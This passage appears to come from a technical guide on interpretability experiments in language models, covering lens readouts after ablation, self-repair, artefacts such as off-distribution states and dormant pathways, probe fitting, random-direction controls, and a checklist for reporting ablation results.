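Dividing the total effect by the direct effect at each layer separates repair from growth in the direct effect. The ratio must reach 1 after the last layer because no later layers remain to respond to the ablation. A gradual rise towards 1 is therefore weak evidence of repair, but a sudden jump after one layer suggests where the repair happens.

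### Reading the lens after the ablation

With lens readouts from later layers, the experimenter can see at which layer the ablated run starts to recover. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) used this approach on models that predict from tabular data, comparing the prediction immediately after a layer ablation with the final prediction. In TabPFN(2.5), accuracy sometimes dropped sharply at first and then recovered almost completely, but it typically did not recover from ablations of early layers.

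Recovery after an ablation is harder to interpret with a tuned lens. The difference between the ablated and original runs may shrink at the next layer because that layer's translator gives less weight to the ablated direction, even if no component compensated for the ablation. The logit lens has no translators and so avoids this problem, but its readout can still change as coordinates drift between layers.

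Measuring the outputs of later components directly can help the experimenter tell whether they compensated for the ablation. Compensation requires at least one later component, or the final normalisation, to change its contribution. If the lens reading recovers but neither the components' contributions nor the normalisation's changes, the recovery came from the readout.

### Telling a correlate from a second copy

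Freezing later components and checking later readouts may still not show whether the ablated direction was only a correlate or carried information that is also stored elsewhere, because later components can behave as before in both cases. The remaining option is to look for the second copy and ablate it too.

In the Eiffel Tower example, suppose ablating the French topic cue at the last position changes the lens's prediction but not the model's answer. The experimenter could train a probe to find copies of the cue along other directions and at the "Tower" position, then ablate all the copies together with the original. If the model stops answering "Paris" only when all of them are gone, it was probably using information that the first ablation left in place. If it still answers "Paris", and later components haven't changed their outputs, the cue was probably only correlated with the answer.

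The larger ablation is also more likely to damage something unrelated. The information at "Tower" may include the building's identity as well as its connection to France, and losing the identity alone could stop the model from finding the city.

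## Controls that separate a real effect from an artefact

Ablating a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The ablation may create a hidden state that no text produces, or switch on a part of the network that normally does nothing.

### Hidden states that no text produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the example of hidden states that fill a disc to show how replacing one coordinate can create an unnatural state. If the disc has a radius of 1, the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, this happens for nearly any shape except a box whose sides run along the coordinates. Mean ablation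 of the first coordinate keeps states inside the disc, but if the states form a ring instead, it moves (1, 0) to the empty centre.

Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention on trained networks produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from one another. Such a shift is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't change what later layers compute, but it misleads if it triggers a computation that ordinary text doesn't. Inserted values can do this, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. Measuring the same distances in a lens test would show which ablations need a closer look.

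### Switching on an inactive pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an artefact that can arise when a direction is a mixture of two others. One is disconnected, meaning that its coordinate varies with the input but later layers ignore it. The other is dormant, meaning that later layers would respond to a change along it but its coordinate stays constant. Intervening on the mixture turns the variation along the disconnected direction into movement along the dormant one.

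Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. They swapped values between inputs, but mean ablation has the same problem. Suppose x averages zero and the current input is 1.

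| Mean-ablated part | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Ablating the halfway direction has the same effect as ablating the third unit, although the network uses neither of the two units that make up that direction. Ablating those two units together leaves the output at 1, which shows that the direction's effect is an artefact.

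Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, on prompts where the model has to choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction in the 3,072 hidden units of one MLP, so that swapping its coordinate between prompts would reverse the model's choice. The swap cut the correct name's lead by 46.7% on average. But at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the swap cut the lead by only 13.5%. Swapping all the MLP's activations slightly increased the lead. They could also find such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so finding one is poor evidence that the MLP learned anything about the task.

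In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good directions. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which both sides agree carries x. Part of that unit's direction also lies in the null space of the output weights. They calculate that removing this part leaves the direction with only 20% of its effect.

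That figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If the remaining part is rescaled to length one, it has the full effect, but the same is true of the misleading halfway direction. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40%, more than the third unit does. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network because it has only one output, so its output weights respond to only one direction.

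Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2, since the swap reversed the model's choice on at most 4.2% of prompts. When the correct name has only a small lead over the other name, a large relative cut in that lead can be trivial. For example, if the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the lead in logits halves, but the model still favours the correct name. Wu and colleagues see such directions as reflecting how a network distributes information, not as illusions. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their small network, where rotating the coordinates exchanges the directions' roles. For real models, they argue that attention heads and MLPs are distinct parts, and that it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating heads contained useful signals that cancelled out.

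The dispute matters less for lens directions, which lie in the residual stream. There, in GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction that reversed the choice on 74.8% of prompts and kept most of its effect when they removed the part that the name-retrieving heads ignore. Wu and colleagues reached about 70% at the same layer. Directions that later layers nearly ignore could still produce artefacts. The mixtures that causal basis extraction sometimes returns have the same structure as the halfway direction.

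### Directions that decode well but do nothing

A poorly fitted direction can cause a misleading null result. *Pretty Linear Liars* studies how this happens with linear probes.

The paper uses two testbeds in which the researchers know what an intervention should do. One is a four-layer transformer trained on a hidden Markov process with three states, for which they can calculate the correct belief and next-token probabilities exactly. The other is Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts that give a person's name followed by "was born in 19". They probe for the birth year in the hidden state at the last token of the name.

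An intervention on Llama replaces the coordinate along the probe's direction with its value from a prompt about another person. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the other in the 1980s, the model's expected decade should move from 2 to 8. The intervention loss is the average squared difference between the model's output after the intervention and the output the new value should produce. A direction is intervention-faithful if its loss is low.

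The paper compares ordinary least squares, ridge regression (which penalises large weights) and distributed alignment search, which trains the direction on intervention results.

| Testbed | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov process | Least squares | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Markov process | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
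| Markov process | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

On both testbeds, least squares decoded best but had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention.

The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal component of the hidden states, the probe's weight is:

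$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

Here cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and there are 8,000 examples. With least squares, where λ is zero, a useful component with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 gets a weight of 0.25. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 will typically have a covariance of about 0.0001 from sampling noise, but dividing by its variance gives it a weight of about 1.1, so it dominates the direction. With λ at 10,000, the useful component's weight falls to 0.19 and the unrelated component's falls to about 0.00009.

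Testing a probe on fresh data doesn't always reveal the problem, because a covariance can persist in new data even if the network doesn't use the component. On held-out Markov sequences, the least-squares probe still decoded about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe but had no effect on the output.

The ridge results warrant some caution. The researchers chose the penalty by its intervention loss, so they would not have found it from decoding accuracy alone. Even the best direction only halved the loss on Llama, the one language model they tested, and they tested only continuous targets.

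The paper tested no lenses, so we can only infer whether translators share this weakness. Translators can rely on correlations too, and light weight decay would act like a small λ. But a translator matches a whole output distribution, and gradient descent adjusts weights slowest along low-variance directions, so a finite training run may never build up the extreme weights that least squares finds.

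Noise weights on low-variance coordinates can affect some ablation tests more than others. Such a weight barely changes the readout, because the coordinate barely moves, so causal basis extraction should rank that direction low. But a token vector depends only on the weights, so it could point mostly along low-variance directions, and ablating it would then move the hidden state very little. A researcher can check for this by comparing the variance along the tuned lens's token vector with the variance along the logit lens's vector for the same word.

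### Random directions of the right size

Each control tests a different explanation for an effect.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions | Any disturbance would do this |
| Random directions matched for variance or displacement | Any disturbance of this size would do this |
| Another token's vector | Any vector from this lens would do this |
| Fresh data | The direction fits peculiarities of the sample |
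| Graded dose | The effect appears only at unnatural values |
| Unrelated task | The ablation damages the model in general |

A random direction that isn't matched for variance is often too weak a control. Suppose mean ablation of a lens direction changes the model's output by 0.05 bits, while ablating a random direction changes it by 0.002 bits. If the hidden states have 25 times as much variance along the lens direction, ablating it produces 25 times the expected squared displacement. For small changes, the effect on the output is roughly proportional to squared displacement, so the difference in variance alone could account for the whole gap.

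An ablation effect of 0.05 bits is weak evidence if ablating random directions with the same variance gives 0.04 bits on average. The spread of the control results also matters. If 99 matched directions give between 0.02 and 0.07 bits, 0.05 is unremarkable, while a result above all 99 would have a one-sided p-value of 0.01. One way to find matched directions is to draw random directions from the covariance of the hidden states and keep those whose variance is close to the target's.

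A simpler control matches displacement by moving each hidden state along a random direction as far as the ablation moved it. But that distance depends on the state's original coordinate along the ablated direction, so the control copies the information into a new direction instead of removing it. Shuffling the distances between inputs avoids this.

Ablating a matched random direction may also remove information that the model uses, because later layers probably depend on many high-variance directions. The control therefore doesn't show what a harmless ablation would do. If ablating the lens direction has no larger effect than ablating the controls, the model may still use that direction, but the experiment gives no evidence that it matters more than the controls.

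### Other tokens, fresh data, doses and unrelated tasks

Vectors for other tokens are a stricter control than random directions, because they come from the same lens and affect the same kind of output. In Minerva-7B, erasing an unrelated token's vector corrected none of the 25 answers. In the more demanding test in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), adding a direction that represents Paris as opposed to Tokyo should raise the log-probability of Paris relative to Tokyo, adding the Tokyo direction should lower it, and random directions should do neither.

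*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses two further controls for directions that steer behaviours such as flattery and refusal. The first is a direction found by the same procedure with shuffled labels, which tests whether the procedure alone produces effective directions. The second is a direction that changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real direction does. The real directions clearly outperformed both controls, as well as random directions of the same length.

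Testing a direction on fresh data shows whether it works beyond the examples used to find it. Wu and colleagues criticise another experiment by Makelov and colleagues for training each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair may have nothing to do with how the model recalls locations. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted its direction separately on two halves of the data. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which suggests that the procedure found a stable direction.

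A graded-dose test replaces only part of the coordinate. For small changes, half an ablation should cause about a quarter of the KL divergence that a full ablation causes. If the output doesn't change until the coordinate leaves its natural range, the intervention may have activated a dormant pathway, although self-repair can also make the response nonlinear. A smooth response doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. In the three-unit network, for example, the output falls linearly as the dose along the halfway direction increases.

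To detect general damage, Raj chose steering settings that lowered accuracy on three general benchmarks by no more than a set limit, then retested them on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen with a limit of one percentage point still met it and changed the target behaviour, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Settings that passed the retest could still harm abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover. With a lens direction, a drop on an unrelated task may also mean that the model uses the direction for that task, since a model could need a direction that encodes English for almost everything it writes.

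### When the target and the control both do nothing

Controls are informative only if the outcome can vary. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B-IT and had the model continue. It sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. Probes on the hidden states predicted the outcome more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

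They then added a probe's direction to the residual stream at 11 strengths. The model gave a wrong answer in 0 of 726 runs where it had originally ignored the error, and in 682 of 726 (94%) where it had originally followed it. Random directions had just as little effect. Among the cases where the model had followed the error, the share of wrong answers at the highest strength was 90.9% with the probe's direction and 89.4% with a random one.

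These outcomes are at a floor and near a ceiling, so they can't show whether the intervention made the model more confident in answers that were already correct or already wrong. Each group could still have moved the other way, but counting wrong answers can miss small changes in log-probability. The dose may also have been too small. Adding a vector of length 10 to a hidden state of length 500 moves it by only 2% of its length, so *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* sets doses as a fraction of the hidden state's length.

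When Jia and Mu steered along eight directions at once, 14 of the 57 cases that had followed the error changed at the strongest setting. Steering could therefore change the outcome, and the null result applies to single directions at the strengths they tried. An earlier summary of their data had suggested an effect, with errors rising from 5.3% to 30.3%. The apparent effect came from pooling groups with different fixed error rates and disappeared when they looked at each group separately.

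The random control in *From Behavior to Mechanism* is more informative because it disturbed the model with little effect on the behaviour under study. In one half of the data, ablating a random direction changed the text of 42 of 50 responses, but the behaviour appeared in 19 responses, compared with 21 without the ablation.

### From decoding to normal use

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability papers often claim more than their evidence supports. They sort claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which runs from association to intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal can be decoded from them. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions,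 but not that they have found the model's refusal mechanism.

Steering and ablation are both interventions, but steering shows only that a direction can change the output. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, the researcher has to remove the natural variation along it and rule out the artefacts above. In the three-unit network, for example, the coordinate along the halfway direction decodes x exactly, and swapping it steers the output perfectly, but the network gets its output from the third unit.

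An average effect over many prompts also doesn't show that the model relied on the direction for a particular prompt. To claim that the model used "Mars" to answer a given question, the researcher has to intervene on the direction while the model answers that question.

### What to report

1. The model, layer, positions, dataset and replacement value.
2. The data and method that produced each direction, and the separate data that tested it.
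3. The variance along each direction, the average displacement, and the distance of the altered states from natural ones.
4. Each important direction's effect on the lens and on the model, in bits, with uncertainty intervals.
5. The full spread of effects from random directions matched for variance.
6. Results for another token's vector and for an unrelated task.
7. Results at several doses within the coordinate's natural range.
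8. The effect of ablating related directions together, and any checks for self-repair.
9. For a null result, another intervention that does change the same outcome.
10. Whether the claim is that the direction is decodable, that it can steer the model or that the model normally relies on it, and for which prompts.
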